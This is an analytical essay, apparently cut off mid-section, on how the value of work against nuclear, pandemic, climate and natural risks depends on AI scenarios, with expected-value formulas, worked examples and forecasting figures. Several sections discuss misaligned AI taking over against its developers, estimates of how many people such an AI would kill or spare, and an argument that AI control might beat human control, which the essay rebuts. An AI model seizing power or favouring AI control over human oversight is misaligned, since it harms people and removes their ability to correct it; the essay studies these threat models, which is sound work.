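# The expected value of reducing nuclear, pandemic, climate and natural risks, given how the AI transition may end

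## The question and the terms it needs

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. Nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and natural hazards such as asteroids could each conceivably cause one, and a small field of researchers, charities and officials works to make that less likely. Advanced AI could cause one too. A growing number of people in and around this field argue that very powerful AI is coming soon, and that work on all the other risks is therefore worth almost nothing. They accept that a nuclear war would be terrible, but think the results of today's work on nuclear war will stop mattering once the AI arrives.

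In 2025 a team at Rethink Priorities, a think tank that compares ways of doing good, wrote an essay against this claim and sorted the case for it into three arguments. The team also had animal welfare and global health in mind, but all three arguments apply to *non-AI risk work*, meaning work that lowers the risk of catastrophe from nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or natural hazards.

The optimistic argument is that if AI far more capable than people arrives and does what people intend, it will design vaccines and track asteroids better than anyone can now, so human effort on these problems in the meantime achieves little. The Rethink Priorities team answered that intelligence removes only some of the obstacles. An invention still has to become a reliable product and come into use, and laws, vested interests or public opinion can stop it at any stage. They give the example of HIV,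 where the drugs work extremely well but political decisions in the United States have taken apart much of the system that delivered them. Even if AI fixes a problem in five years, people are still exposed to it until then.

The pessimistic argument holds that misaligned AI (AI with goals that humans did not intend) will kill everyone or take permanent control, so lowering the risk of nuclear war in 2060 would help nobody. The team replied that the value lost depends on how probable the AI disaster is. A full nuclear war would also make most other projects pointless, yet hardly anyone wants all other work to stop until nuclear war is impossible. Someone who puts the probability of an AI disaster at 10% should discount the value of other work by roughly a tenth.

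The argument from disruption does not depend on whether AI will go well. The argument is that AI will change technology, politics and the economy so much that present plans will be obsolete, so it is sensible to save money and wait until the changes settle. The team pointed out that this would also rule out a good deal of AI safety work, since nobody knows what future AI systems or the laws around them will look like, and that a field which pauses loses its experts. Waiting is also a problem for existential risk because if a pandemic kills everyone in the meantime, nobody will be left to carry out the better plan.

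The *AI transition* is the period in which AI becomes able to transform the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. All three arguments treat it as a bottleneck through which the value of the whole future has to pass. The team doubted that the transition would be a single event of that kind. But even if it is, non-AI risk work is unusual because it affects whether humanity reaches the transition at all. Preventing an extinction-level pandemic a few years beforehand plainly affects this, while better housing for hens has little bearing on it.

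### Undercut or outweighed

The essay dealt with only one of two claims that people often confuse. AI *undercuts* a nuclear programme if it reduces the good that the programme does. AI safety work *outweighs* the programme if it does more good for the same money. Either claim can be true without the other. Suppose a million dollars spent on nuclear risk would do 10 units of good in a world without powerful AI. If AI will cancel nine of those units, it undercuts the programme, but the programme may still be the best option if AI safety work turns out to be hopeless. If AI will cancel none of them, but a million dollars of AI safety work does 100 units of good, the programme is as good as it ever was, but a funder should still choose AI safety work over it.

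A reader argued in the comments that the main reason to put AI first is that AI is a big deal, so making it go better is important, and that the authors had set this reason aside. On this view, plenty of other work looks about as valuable as before, but that is irrelevant to whether AI should come first. Hayley Clatterbuck, replying for the authors, said they had wanted a question small enough to answer. She granted that their question would be unimportant if non-AI projects were "never undercut but always outweighed", but doubted that this holds in general.

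The reader rejected the "never undercut" half, since AI obviously undercuts some projects, but found it plausible that AI almost always outweighs them and saw nothing in the essay that counted against this. Asked whether AI mattered less than people suppose or made other work matter more, Clatterbuck thought there were cases of each. There might be very large interventions on problems where AI will be of little help, such as climate change. AI can also raise the value of existing work. She said that making it harder to buy the ingredients of biological weapons is a good bet at present but not a great one, because attackers mainly lack knowledge. If AI supplies that knowledge, controlling the ingredients looks like a much better bet.

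The reader seems right that if AI safety work is better by a wide enough margin, the amount of undercutting doesn't affect the choice. But whether other work is "almost always outweighed" depends on how its value compares with that of AI safety work, and undercutting changes its value. Another commenter proposed a milder version of the original claim, in which AI removes perhaps 50 to 90% of the value of other work. If nuclear work would otherwise do three times as much good per dollar as AI safety work, losing half of its value leaves it ahead and losing 90% puts it well behind. If it would otherwise do a hundredth as much good, it is behind even without the loss. Clatterbuck agreed that the prospect of AI solving a problem can take "chunks" out of the value of working on it now, but she didn't want to replace one blanket rule with another, since AI may also worsen the problem or raise the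 stakes.

Few people are comparing causes with each other, the comparison needed to settle the reader's point. Clatterbuck, Moss and colleagues (2025) observed in *Cause prio cruxes in 2026?* that the vast majority of research now compares interventions within a single cause, and that AI doesn't fit neatly into any of the traditional causes.

### Catastrophe, expected value and the three scenarios

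*Extinction* is one kind of existential catastrophe. A permanent worldwide tyranny would be another, because even if everyone lived through its arrival, humanity would have lost most of what it could have become. A war that killed four billion people would not be one if the survivors eventually rebuilt.

The *expected value* of an action is the average value of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. For risk work the simplest version is a product. If a programme lowers the probability of existential catastrophe by Δp, and V is the value of the future that humanity would otherwise lose, then

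expected value = Δp × V.

If a programme removes a tenth of a 1 in 1,000 risk, Δp is 1 in 10,000 and the programme is worth one ten-thousandth of V. V is enormous on most views that count future generations, which is why people in this field take such small probabilities seriously.

V also depends on AI, because the future that a programme saves might be very good or might be ended by AI a decade later. Three scenarios cover the possibilities. In *misaligned takeover*, AI systems with goals humans did not intend permanently take control, which is an existential catastrophe whether or not people survive it. In *aligned superintelligence*, AI far more capable than humans arrives and acts as humans intend. *Delay or muddling through* covers all other cases, in which the transition comes late, stays partial, or does not decide humanity's future either way. The models that test the claim assign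 each scenario a probability, estimate the value of non-AI risk work in it, and add up the probability-weighted values.

Delay or muddling through is the easiest of these to forget. Bertrand Russell predicted in 1951 that, barring something unforeseeable, the century would end in human extinction, a return to barbarism, or a single world government that held all the major weapons, but none of these happened.

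### From a yearly hazard to a cumulative probability

A *hazard rate* is the probability per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Published estimates usually cover a much longer period, such as a century, so comparing them with a date for the AI transition means converting one into the other. If the hazard rate is h in every year, humanity gets through one year with probability 1 − h and through T years with probability (1 − h)^T. The cumulative probability of catastrophe is what remains:

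P = 1 − (1 − h)^T, and in reverse, h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T).

Multiplying h by T gives nearly the same answer when the hazard is small, but is far off when it is large. At 2% a year, the risk over 78 years is about 79%, while multiplication gives an impossible 156%.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions) and 80 experts spent about four months estimating the probabilities of various disasters and debating them in teams. The median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. If the hazard is constant over those 78 years, it is about 0.052% a year (1 in 1,900), or about 0.5% a decade.

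The hazard need not be constant, though, and the forecasts for earlier dates suggest that superforecasters did not think it was. They put the risk of nuclear catastrophe at 0.5% by 2030 and 1.83% by 2050, where a constant rate would give 0.42% and 1.45%, so they placed somewhat more of the risk early. They placed more of the risk of nuclear extinction late, giving 0.001% by 2030, 0.01% by 2050 and 0.074% by 2100. If AI transformed the world in 2050, a little under half of the century's risk of nuclear catastrophe would come before the transition, but only about a seventh of its risk of nuclear extinction. These are group medians for each date separately, so any single forecaster may not have held the whole pattern. Still, the amount of nuclear risk that AI could arrive in time to remove depends a good deal on whether one counts catastrophe or extinction.

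### Published estimates of the risks

The best-known figures are the philosopher Toby Ord's best guesses in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He discussed the main ones again in a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, compared many of Ord's estimates with the tournament's results. The tournament columns below give superforecasters' medians, followed in some rows by subject experts' medians.

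| Source of risk | Ord (2020): existential catastrophe within 100 years | Direction of change, Ord (2024) | Tournament (2022): extinction by 2100 | Tournament (2022): over 10% of humanity dies, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | up | 0.074%; experts 0.55% | 4%; experts 8% |
| Climate change | 0.1% | down | no figure | no figure |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | mixed, for pandemics as a whole | 0.01%; experts 1% | 0.8% |
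| Natural pandemics | 0.01% | mixed, for pandemics as a whole | 0.0018% | 1%; experts 0.85% |
| Other natural hazards | 0.01% | not covered | 0.0043% | 0.05% |
| Misaligned AI (the tournament: any AI) | 10% | mixed | 0.38%; experts 3% | 2.13%; experts 12% |
| All sources | 16.7% | no overall figure | 1%; experts 6% | 9%; experts 20% |

The columns measure different things. Ord's figures include any permanent loss of humanity's potential, with or without extinction, and cover the period to about 2120. The tournament defined extinction as a population below 5,000, and catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, which people could well recover from. The pandemic forecasts come from a separate survey, which the institute ran after the main tournament because its funders worried about spreading dangerous information. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about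 biorisk?*, found that superforecasters gave lower probabilities than biorisk experts on every pandemic question except the one about natural pandemics that kill a tenth of humanity.

Ord gave no new numerical estimates in 2024, because he had rounded most of the old ones to the nearest factor of ten and none had changed that much. He thought nuclear risk had risen. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers closer to war, the New START treaty between the United States and Russia was due to expire in February 2026, and the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had withdrawn from the field. He thought climate risk had fallen, because emissions were no longer heading for the worst standard pathway and the UN's climate panel had narrowed its likely range for how much a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm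 the planet, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. For pandemics, he weighed very fast vaccine development against weak institutions and AI that could help attackers, and found it unclear whether the risk had risen or fallen.

Ord and the superforecasters roughly agree on the ratio of nuclear risk to natural risk, but not on the ratio of AI risk to nuclear risk, which is 100 to 1 for Ord and about 5 to 1 in the superforecasters' extinction forecasts. Hadshar's claim that they agree on the ratios between the risks, if not on their size, therefore holds for the first comparison but not the second. The difference matters for the outweighing claim, because removing a tenth of AI risk reduces total risk 100 times as much as removing a tenth of nuclear risk on Ord's figures, and about 5 times as much on the superforecasters'. On the tournament's catastrophe measure, superforecasters put the risk from nuclear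 war at nearly twice the risk from AI.

These figures are all subjective estimates. Ord warned readers not to treat his as objective or precise, and said he meant them to show the right order of magnitude (quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*). Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) call the tournament's forecasts "probability judgments" in their peer-reviewed account, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, and report that months of argument barely moved either side. Even for nuclear war, with almost 80 years of history to draw on, participants disagreed about whether the historical base rate was zero, one or two events. The wording of a question can also affect the estimates. In the comments on the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a reader noted that members of the public gave extinction estimates six orders of magnitude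 lower when the question used odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the effect was probably weaker among tournament participants, but nobody had tested that.

The AI row needs the most caution. Superforecasters' 0.38% includes their doubt that advanced AI would arrive at all. In a follow-up survey, the superforecasters who responded raised their estimate from 0.225% to 1% when asked to assume that AI able to substitute fully for human labour arrives by 2070. Forecasting also closed on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall, though both groups had underestimated AI progress. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right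 and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters had given a 9.3% probability to the score that language models later reached on MATH, a test of mathematical problem-solving, and experts had given 21.4%.

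## How the value of non-AI risk work is split by AI scenario

The date of the AI transition affects both parts of the product Δp × V. If the transition comes in 5 years, a nuclear war has little time to come first. If it comes in 50, a war has ten times as long, but the future that the programme saves may also be a different one. So the calculation has to go scenario by scenario:

value of the programme = Σ w × Δp × (V − D), where the sum runs over the AI scenarios.

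The scenario weight, w, is the probability of the scenario if no other catastrophe comes first. Δp now counts only catastrophes that come before the transition, V is the value of the future in that scenario if humanity reaches the transition, and D is the value of whatever remains after the catastrophe. w, Δp and V differ between scenarios, but D usually doesn't, because a catastrophe in 2029 leaves the same world behind whichever AI would have arrived in 2031.

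The formula subtracts D because preventing a catastrophe gains only the difference in value between the future without it and the future with it. For extinction, the natural choice for D is zero. D could be higher if, for example, another intelligent species later evolved on Earth and did something worthwhile, and saving humanity would then gain a little less.

### The cut in risk before the transition

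Suppose the hazard rate is h, the programme removes a fraction f of it, and T years pass before the transition. Humanity survives those years with probability (1 − h)^T without the programme and (1 − (1 − f)h)^T with it. Δp is the difference, and for small risks it is very nearly

Δp ≈ f × h × T.

With a hazard of 0.02% a year, a 10% cut and 50 years of exposure, this short formula gives 0.001 and the exact one gives 0.00099. With a hazard of 2% a year, the short formula gives 0.1 but the exact one gives only 0.039, because a world that the programme saves from one war will often be lost to a later one. Other hazards also reduce the gain, since a world that avoids nuclear war may still have a pandemic. Δp is therefore, strictly, the fall in the probability of catastrophe from all sources combined, and it is smaller when background risk is high.

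Multiplying by T makes sense only for risks that build up over time. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between *state risks* and *step risks*. State risks, such as asteroids and nuclear war, accumulate for as long as the world remains vulnerable to them. Step risks come all at once with a particular event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence. The formula therefore includes AI takeover as a scenario weight and nuclear war as a yearly rate times a number of years. Engineered pandemics are harder to classify. The paper treats them as a step risk because they depend on technology that is still developing, but once the tools are widespread, the danger will be present every year. If the hazard changes from year to year, the sum of the yearly hazards replaces h × T.

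A programme may also keep lowering risk after the transition. That benefit needs a separate term, Σ w × Δq × (V − D), where Δq is the cut in the probability of a later catastrophe, because the hazard and the programme's remaining effect will both be different by then. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, similarly assumes one yearly risk of death before superintelligence and a much lower one after a successful launch. He concedes in a footnote that AI may spread gradually through the economy, with no single moment of launch, but thinks that the main considerations are easier to see with a definite date and should carry over to the gradual case. The same argument could be made for treating exposure as a number of years with a definite end.

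### A worked example

The example below will return in later sections. Its inputs are inventions that keep the arithmetic easy, and nobody should read them as forecasts.

This example assumes a programme that cuts the yearly risk of extinction through nuclear war by 10%, from 0.02% to 0.018%. The cut lasts until the transition, however long that takes, which favours the programme in the slow scenario. Extinction has value 0, and the future under aligned superintelligence has value 1. The post-transition term is zero.

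| Scenario | Weight | Exposure | Cut in probability of extinction | Value of the future | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned takeover | 0.2 | 5 years | 0.0001 | 0 | 0 |
| Aligned superintelligence | 0.5 | 5 years | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.00005 |
| Delay or muddling through | 0.3 | 50 years | 0.001 | 0.3 | 0.00009 |
| Total | 1 | | | | 0.00014 |

The programme is worth 0.00014 times as much as the future that aligned superintelligence would bring. This is equivalent to moving 0.014 percentage points of probability (about 1 in 7,000) from extinction to that future.

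About 64% of the value comes from the delay branch, even though aligned superintelligence is more probable and leads to a future more than three times as good. Weight times value is 0.5 for aligned superintelligence and 0.09 for delay, so the aligned branch would contribute 5.6 times as much if both branches had the same exposure to war. But the exposure is ten times as long under delay, which more than offsets that difference. The two branches would contribute equally if the exposure under delay were 28 years instead of 50, or if the value of the future there were 0.17 instead of 0.3.

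The hazard and the size of the cut multiply every row equally, so they don't affect this split. The hazard of 0.02% a year, or about 2% a century, is 20 times Ord's estimate for nuclear war and roughly 60% of his estimate for engineered pandemics. Using Ord's nuclear figure lowers the total to 0.000007, but delay still accounts for 64% of it.

The value of 0.3 for delay is much more open to dispute, and it depends partly on whose lives count. Bostrom counts only people alive today. He estimates that they have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence and about 1,400 years with it if the launch succeeds, since medicine might then keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old. If value were proportional to these life expectancies, delay would be worth about 0.03 instead of 0.3, and its share of the total would fall to about 15%. Even that share is too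 high, because many people alive today would already have died before a war late in the 50 years. Someone who cares mainly about future generations has no reason to accept such a low ratio, since humanity could still do very well after a slow transition.

D also matters, but less. If the world after human extinction had a value of 0.1 instead of 0, the total would fall by about a quarter, to 0.0001. The takeover branch would become slightly negative, because a takeover world, with a value of 0, would be worse than the world after extinction.

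### Why the weights assume no earlier catastrophe

A weight of 0.5 for aligned superintelligence means that humanity has a 50% chance of reaching it if nothing else destroys humanity first. The overall chance is lower, because another catastrophe could come first. The two chances are almost the same in the example, but they can differ greatly in a more dangerous world.

Suppose that in every scenario there is a 20% risk that nuclear war ends humanity before the transition, and that the chance of aligned superintelligence is 0.5 if humanity survives until then. The overall chance of aligned superintelligence is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. A programme that eliminated the nuclear risk would raise this to 0.5, so its value in the aligned branch is 0.1. With the conditional weight of 0.5, the formula correctly gives 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.1. But a forecaster asked how likely aligned superintelligence is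 might well answer 0.4. Using that as the weight gives 0.4 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.08, which understates the benefit by a fifth. This is double counting, because the risk of nuclear war lowers the weight and then also limits the time or probability over which the programme's benefit can arise.

The 0.4 is also a poor choice for a fixed input because the programme itself changes it. The 0.5 stays the same as long as preventing a war doesn't change how the AI transition would go.

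*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* has the same structure. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the range of human abilities.) It covers when humanity should launch a superintelligent system if waiting makes the launch safer but leaves people exposed to other dangers for longer. A good outcome requires that humanity survive the background risk until the launch and that the launch then succeed, so its probability is the product of those two probabilities. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the launch's chance of success grows by a larger percentage each year than the yearly background risk. If the chance of success already included the chance of dying before the launch, the model would count that danger twice and give a launch date that is too early.

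However, the launch model has only one kind of success, so it ignores the possibility that some good outcomes are much better than others, as acknowledged in a footnote. This may be tolerable for choosing a launch date, but for valuing nuclear work it would remove the difference between 1 and 0.3 in the example, and with it much of the reason for having separate branches.

Unconditional forecasts can be corrected by dividing each scenario's probability by the chance of surviving that scenario's own exposure. Simply scaling them all up until they add to 1 gives the wrong weights when exposures differ. If the hazard in the earlier example were 2% a year, humanity would survive 5 years with probability 90% and 50 years with probability 36%, so its chances of reaching each outcome would be about 0.18 for takeover, 0.45 for aligned superintelligence and 0.11 for delay. Scaling these up would give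 delay a weight of 0.15, half of the correct 0.3, because humanity often wouldn't survive the longer wait. At 0.02% a year the error is negligible, since humanity survives even the 50 years 99% of the time.

Catastrophes that AI helps to cause can be double counted in another way. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, puts the probability of an AGI-related existential catastrophe at about 12%, assuming that someone develops AGI by 2070. Only about half of this comes from loss of control over an AGI system. The rest includes existing dangers that AI makes worse. If terrorists use AI to engineer a pandemic before the transition, that pandemic belongs in the hazard rate. Someone who uses the whole 12% as the weight for misaligned takeover and also raises the pandemic hazard rate to allow for AI counts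 these pandemics twice, and puts some preventable ones in a scenario where prevention is worth nothing.

### Why averages cannot replace the branches

The value of non-AI risk work depends on which waiting times until the transition go with which futures. Multiplying the average waiting time by the average value of the future ignores this pairing, so each branch has to be calculated separately.

Suppose two forecasters each think the transition is equally likely to come in 5 years or in 45. The first expects the future to be worth 1 after a fast transition and 0 after a slow one, and the second expects the reverse. Both have an average exposure of 25 years and an average future value of 0.5, so the shortcut gives the same answer for both. But the programme protects a valuable future for only 5 years on the first forecaster's view, and for 45 years on the second's. With the same hazard and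 the same cut, the programme is therefore worth nine times as much on the second forecaster's view.

In symbols,

average of (T × V) = average T × average V + covariance of T and V.

The shortcut omits the covariance between the length of the wait and the value of the future. In the running example, long waits tend to go with mediocre futures, so the covariance is negative and the shortcut gives too high a figure, about 0.00022 instead of 0.00014.

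The average value of the future is a misleading guide to the value of preventing catastrophes, for a related reason. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the AI transition, models the expected value of the future as roughly S × F. S (surviving) is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and F (flourishing) is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. This is a reasonable way to estimate what the future as a whole is worth, but multiplying an increase in S by F would probably overstate the value of that increase. *Introducing Better Futures* warns that if someone succeeds in preventing an extinction-level catastrophe, the world they have saved will probably flourish less than average, perhaps much less.

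In the example, the average value of the future across the three scenarios is 0.59, but the average world that the programme saves is worth only 0.38. This is the value the programme adds, 0.00014, divided by the total probability that it prevents extinction, 0.00037. Four-fifths of the saved worlds are in the delay branch, where there was more time for something to go wrong. There could be a further effect within each branch if the worlds that come close to nuclear war are also badly governed in other ways, but the example leaves this out.

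### Whether three scenarios are enough

The AI transition could go in more than three ways, but not every outcome needs its own branch. Two outcomes can share one, using their averages, if they have the same exposure or the same value, because the covariance between exposure and value is then zero. If both differ, merging the outcomes can distort the result.

An aligned AI that serves a tyrant is hard to classify. It acts as humans intend, since a dictator is a human, but counting a permanent worldwide tyranny as aligned superintelligence with a value of 1 is plainly wrong. Suppose this case takes 0.1 of the 0.5 weight on aligned AI, leaving 0.4 for the rest, and that its future is worth 0.1. A separate branch for it would contribute 0.000001, and the remaining aligned branch 0.00004. A single aligned branch with an average value of 0.82 gives the same sum, because the AI arrives after 5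 years whether or not it serves a tyrant. The total falls from 0.00014 to 0.00013.

The tyranny could also be worse than extinction. If its value were −1, it would contribute −0.00001 and the total would be 0.00012, because in that branch the programme keeps people alive for something worse than death. A single branch with a lower average value would still give the correct total, but a separate line in the table would make the harm easier to notice.

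If a dictator's AI can control one country but not the world, the case belongs in the delay branch instead, even though the AI is obedient. Nuclear-armed rivals would remain, so the risk of war would last a long time, as it does in that branch.

The other difficult case is a takeover that people survive. They might live well, and the AI systems might build something of value. This case also requires changing only V. Raising the value of the takeover branch from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.000002 to the total. Even if a takeover world were as good as one with aligned superintelligence, it would add only 0.00002, or a seventh of the baseline result, because the branch has a small weight and a short exposure. The value assigned to this branch matters more if takeover gets a much higher weight.

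Both cases fit with a wider objection, made in Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, to dividing futures into good ones and worthless ones. Nobody knows whether societies converge on the same values, or how much better the best uses of resources are than ordinary ones, so a person who spreads their belief over many theories about this should expect outcomes spread across the middle of the range. That seems right, but the table can account for it without dozens of branches if its 0 and 1 stand for averages over quite varied futures.

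A more systematic way to choose the scenarios is to ask where the argument that AI will destroy humanity could fail. Hawthorne and his co-authors do this in a philosophical paper on "survival stories". The argument has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. In every story where humanity survives, one of the premises is false. This division suits the formula because the length of exposure to nuclear risk depends on which premise fails. If AI never becomes extremely powerful, perhaps because of scientific barriers, nothing removes the nuclear risk and the exposure has no natural end. If AI does become extremely powerful and humanity survives anyway, the exposure may be short.

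Delay is the weakest of the three scenarios because it combines a transition that comes in 20 years with one that never comes, and these probably differ in both exposure and value. Suppose half of the delay weight goes to worlds with 20 years of exposure and half to worlds with 80, so that the average is still 50. If the 20-year worlds are worth 0.5 and the 80-year worlds 0.1, the average value is still 0.3, but the branch contributes 0.000054 instead of 0.00009. If those values are swapped, it contributes 0.000126. The value of the whole programme then ranges from 0.0001 to 0.00018, a far wider range than either awkward case produced, so the best way to add a fourth scenario is to split delay.

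## Worlds that end in misaligned takeover

The takeover branch contributes nothing in the running example, because its future has a value of 0. That can look too obvious to need an argument. If a misaligned AI takes over in 2031, what good did it do to prevent a nuclear war in 2029? But the conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The AI takes over on schedule unless another catastrophe ends humanity first.
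2. The years that people live before the takeover are too few to matter.
3. Nothing of value remains after the takeover.
4. Nothing of value would remain after the earlier catastrophe either.

If all four premises hold, V and D are both zero, and so is their difference. Premise 1 only defines the branch, but premises 2 to 4 are claims about the world and about morality, and each could be false.

### The years before a takeover

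V leaves out the years before the transition. This hardly matters to someone who cares equally about all future generations, since five years are negligible compared with millions. It matters much more to someone who thinks that creating new people has little or no value and that extinction is bad mainly for the people it kills. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* starts from that view and points out that extinction would still kill billions of people prematurely.

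Suppose 8 billion people are alive. The programme lowers the probability of extinction by 0.0001 over the five years, so it prevents 800,000 deaths in expectation. A war that could come at any time in those five years would come, on average, 2.5 years before the takeover. If the takeover then kills everyone, the programme gains

8 billion × 0.0001 × 2.5 years = 2 million life-years.

If there were no takeover and people had the 40 years left that Bostrom estimates, the gain would be 32 million life-years. The takeover therefore destroys about 94% of the benefit to people alive today, but the remaining 2 million life-years are still a lot. If the programme cost a billion dollars (another invented figure), each life-year would cost $500, which is very cheap by the standards of health services in rich countries. Ord's estimate of nuclear risk is a twentieth of the hazard in the example, and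 using it would raise the cost to $10,000 per life-year.

If the takeover came after 10 years instead of 5, a war would be twice as likely to happen first and its victims would lose twice as many years of life, so the gain would rise to about 8 million life-years.

The calculation also leaves out wars that kill many people without ending humanity, which are much more likely than extinction over a short period. The superforecasters' median estimate for 2030 was 500 times higher for nuclear catastrophe than for nuclear extinction. Even if every such catastrophe killed just a tenth of humanity, catastrophes would account for about 50 times as many expected deaths as extinction. Premise 2 is therefore false for anyone concerned mainly with people alive today, but roughly true for anyone concerned mainly with the far future.

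### What survives a takeover

*But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an AI with no concern for humans or other sentient life would destroy all sentient life that began on Earth. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, accepts this for an AI that has all the power and no reason of any kind to keep people alive. Such an AI would probably kill people as a by-product of industrial expansion, for example by boiling the oceans.

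But even a very weak reason might be enough for the AI to spare humans, because keeping them alive would probably delay its expansion by less than a month and would use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. The AI might care about people slightly, or aliens it met later might reward it for having spared them. Redwood Research puts the chance of some small motive like these at about 85%. The motive might still not be enough, perhaps because several AIs were racing each other and none could risk the delay, so the chance that a small motive exists and suffices is about 70%.

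The AI could also kill people to make the takeover easier, or because it wants them dead. Taking these causes together, Redwood Research estimates that a takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction and would, in expectation, kill about half of the people now alive.

A reader of the notes agreed with the structure of the argument but put the chance that the AI would care about humans even a little at only 10 to 15%. The reader argued that developers who could make an AI really care about humans would probably have prevented the takeover, and that if some trace of the intended goal did survive, the AI would more likely satisfy it with crude simulated humans who constantly praise its work. Others are more hopeful than Redwood Research. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, observed that people who give great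 weight to the far future had shifted their attention from extinction towards other risks from AI. Someone who replied to her put the chance that the human species survives past 2100 after losing power to AI at more than 50%, and perhaps at 80% or more. It is not surprising that these estimates vary so much, since they are all guesses about the motives of systems that nobody has built.

Redwood Research doubts that moderate disagreements about the death toll should change what people do, but these disagreements affect the life-years calculation a good deal. If half of humanity survives the takeover and lives another 35 years in tolerable conditions, the people the programme saves from war gain an average of 20 years each instead of 2.5, and the total rises from 2 million life-years to 16 million. If the takeover kills 90% of humanity, the total is about 5 million.

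Whether people survive matters less to the value of the far future, because the AI would control nearly everything and the survivors might be living in a shelter on a ruined planet. Giving the takeover branch a value of 0.05 instead of 0 raises the total in the running example by under 1%. For someone nearly sure of takeover, with weights of 0.9 for takeover, 0.05 for aligned superintelligence and 0.05 for delay, the same change raises the total by over 20%.

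The AI's own activities could also have value. JKM (2026), in *Longtermist EA's Hidden Human Bias*, argues that effective altruists, who aim to be impartial, have assumed too readily that human control is better than AI control. Citing a Forethought essay by Tom Davidson, JKM suggests that present AI systems are nicer than humans and that future ones will be more competent, so they might manage the future better. JKM concedes that AIs which are nice in training may not be nice after a takeover. This seems to be a bigger problem for the argument than JKM allows, because this branch contains only AIs that seized power against their developers' intentions, and good behaviour by today's systems is weak evidence of how such AIs would behave.

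### When a longer future is a worse one

A takeover world, like a permanent tyranny, could also be worse than extinction. The programme would then do harm in this branch, because it would prevent a terrible outcome, extinction in 2029, but let humanity survive to build the AI that causes a worse one.

The main reason to fear this is that an AI might create enormous numbers of beings who suffer. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect nearly all of the future's value or disvalue to depend on space settlement, since most future beings would live there. An AI that spread through space might use sentient programs as workers or run them in simulations, and might do so regardless of whether they suffered. Nobody knows how such minds would feel by default. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest that evolution may have made animal pain more intense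 than animal pleasure, but the same pressure would not apply to designed minds.

Their overall conclusion is optimistic, but much of the case for optimism doesn't apply after a misaligned takeover. They argue, for example, that human survival has some *option value*, because wiser descendants could decide against settling space if it would do more harm than good. This value is small even without a takeover, since descendants good enough to make that decision would probably have settled space in a decent way. After a takeover it disappears, because the AI makes the decision.

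Another of their arguments does apply here. Future agents could want what people would want on reflection, the exact opposite, or something unrelated, and there are vastly more unrelated goals than exactly opposite ones. A misaligned AI would therefore rarely set out to create suffering. Redwood Research mentions two exceptions, both of which seem unlikely. Training might leave an AI with strange preferences about humans in particular, or an AI might hurt people to carry out a threat. Otherwise, suffering would be a side effect of the AI pursuing other goals, but those side effects could just as well include happiness or involve no conscious beings at all. On a view that counts happiness and suffering equally, an expected value near zero looks reasonable, though the uncertainty is huge.

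The case for a clearly negative value therefore depends on moral assumptions as well as empirical ones. It assumes that outcomes matter, rather than duties or rights, and that the welfare of beings in the far future counts and adds up across individuals, so that very many of them can outweigh everyone alive today. The case is much stronger if preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness, because a takeover world with equal amounts of both is then bad. Some people go further and hold that no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering. They may not give the aligned future a value of 1 either, since even a very good civilisation spread across many planets could contain some terrible lives. For someone who counts only people alive today, the takeover branch is negative only if survivors end up with lives worse than death.

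People who don't focus on suffering can also have some doubts about the value of human survival. JKM thinks survival might spread factory farming to other planets, and is unsure whether it is good in expectation. In an Effective Altruism Forum *Discussion Thread* (2025), zdgroff described the value of a surviving future as positive "but not robustly so". zdgroff wrote that the main argument for optimism is that spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading. That argument is weaker after a misaligned takeover, because the AI doing the spreading may have no interest in happiness.

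With the original weights, the total turns negative only if the takeover world has a value below −7, which would make it more than seven times as bad as the aligned future is good. For someone who is nearly sure of takeover, the threshold is much closer to zero. With a weight of 0.9 on takeover and 0.05 on each of the other two branches, those two branches together contribute only 0.00002, and the total turns negative once takeover has a value below about −0.22.

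Even a negative estimate of the value of survival, such as −0.22, would be no reason to welcome a nuclear war or a pandemic. Most such disasters would kill huge numbers of people without ending humanity, and the danger of takeover would remain. The estimate also depends on the probability of takeover and the value of the world that follows, both very uncertain, and anyone who reaches it should allow for being wrong about both. Almost everyone else wants humanity to survive, which gives even someone who doubts that survival is good a strong reason not to work against it. It is more sensible to look for work that makes the future better if humanity survives.

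### The Existence Neutrality Hypothesis

Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that aliens might settle the regions humanity would have reached, so premise 4 could fail even if no other intelligent species evolves on Earth. Extinction may not prevent the bad future a pessimist fears, because someone else might create one just as bad or worse.

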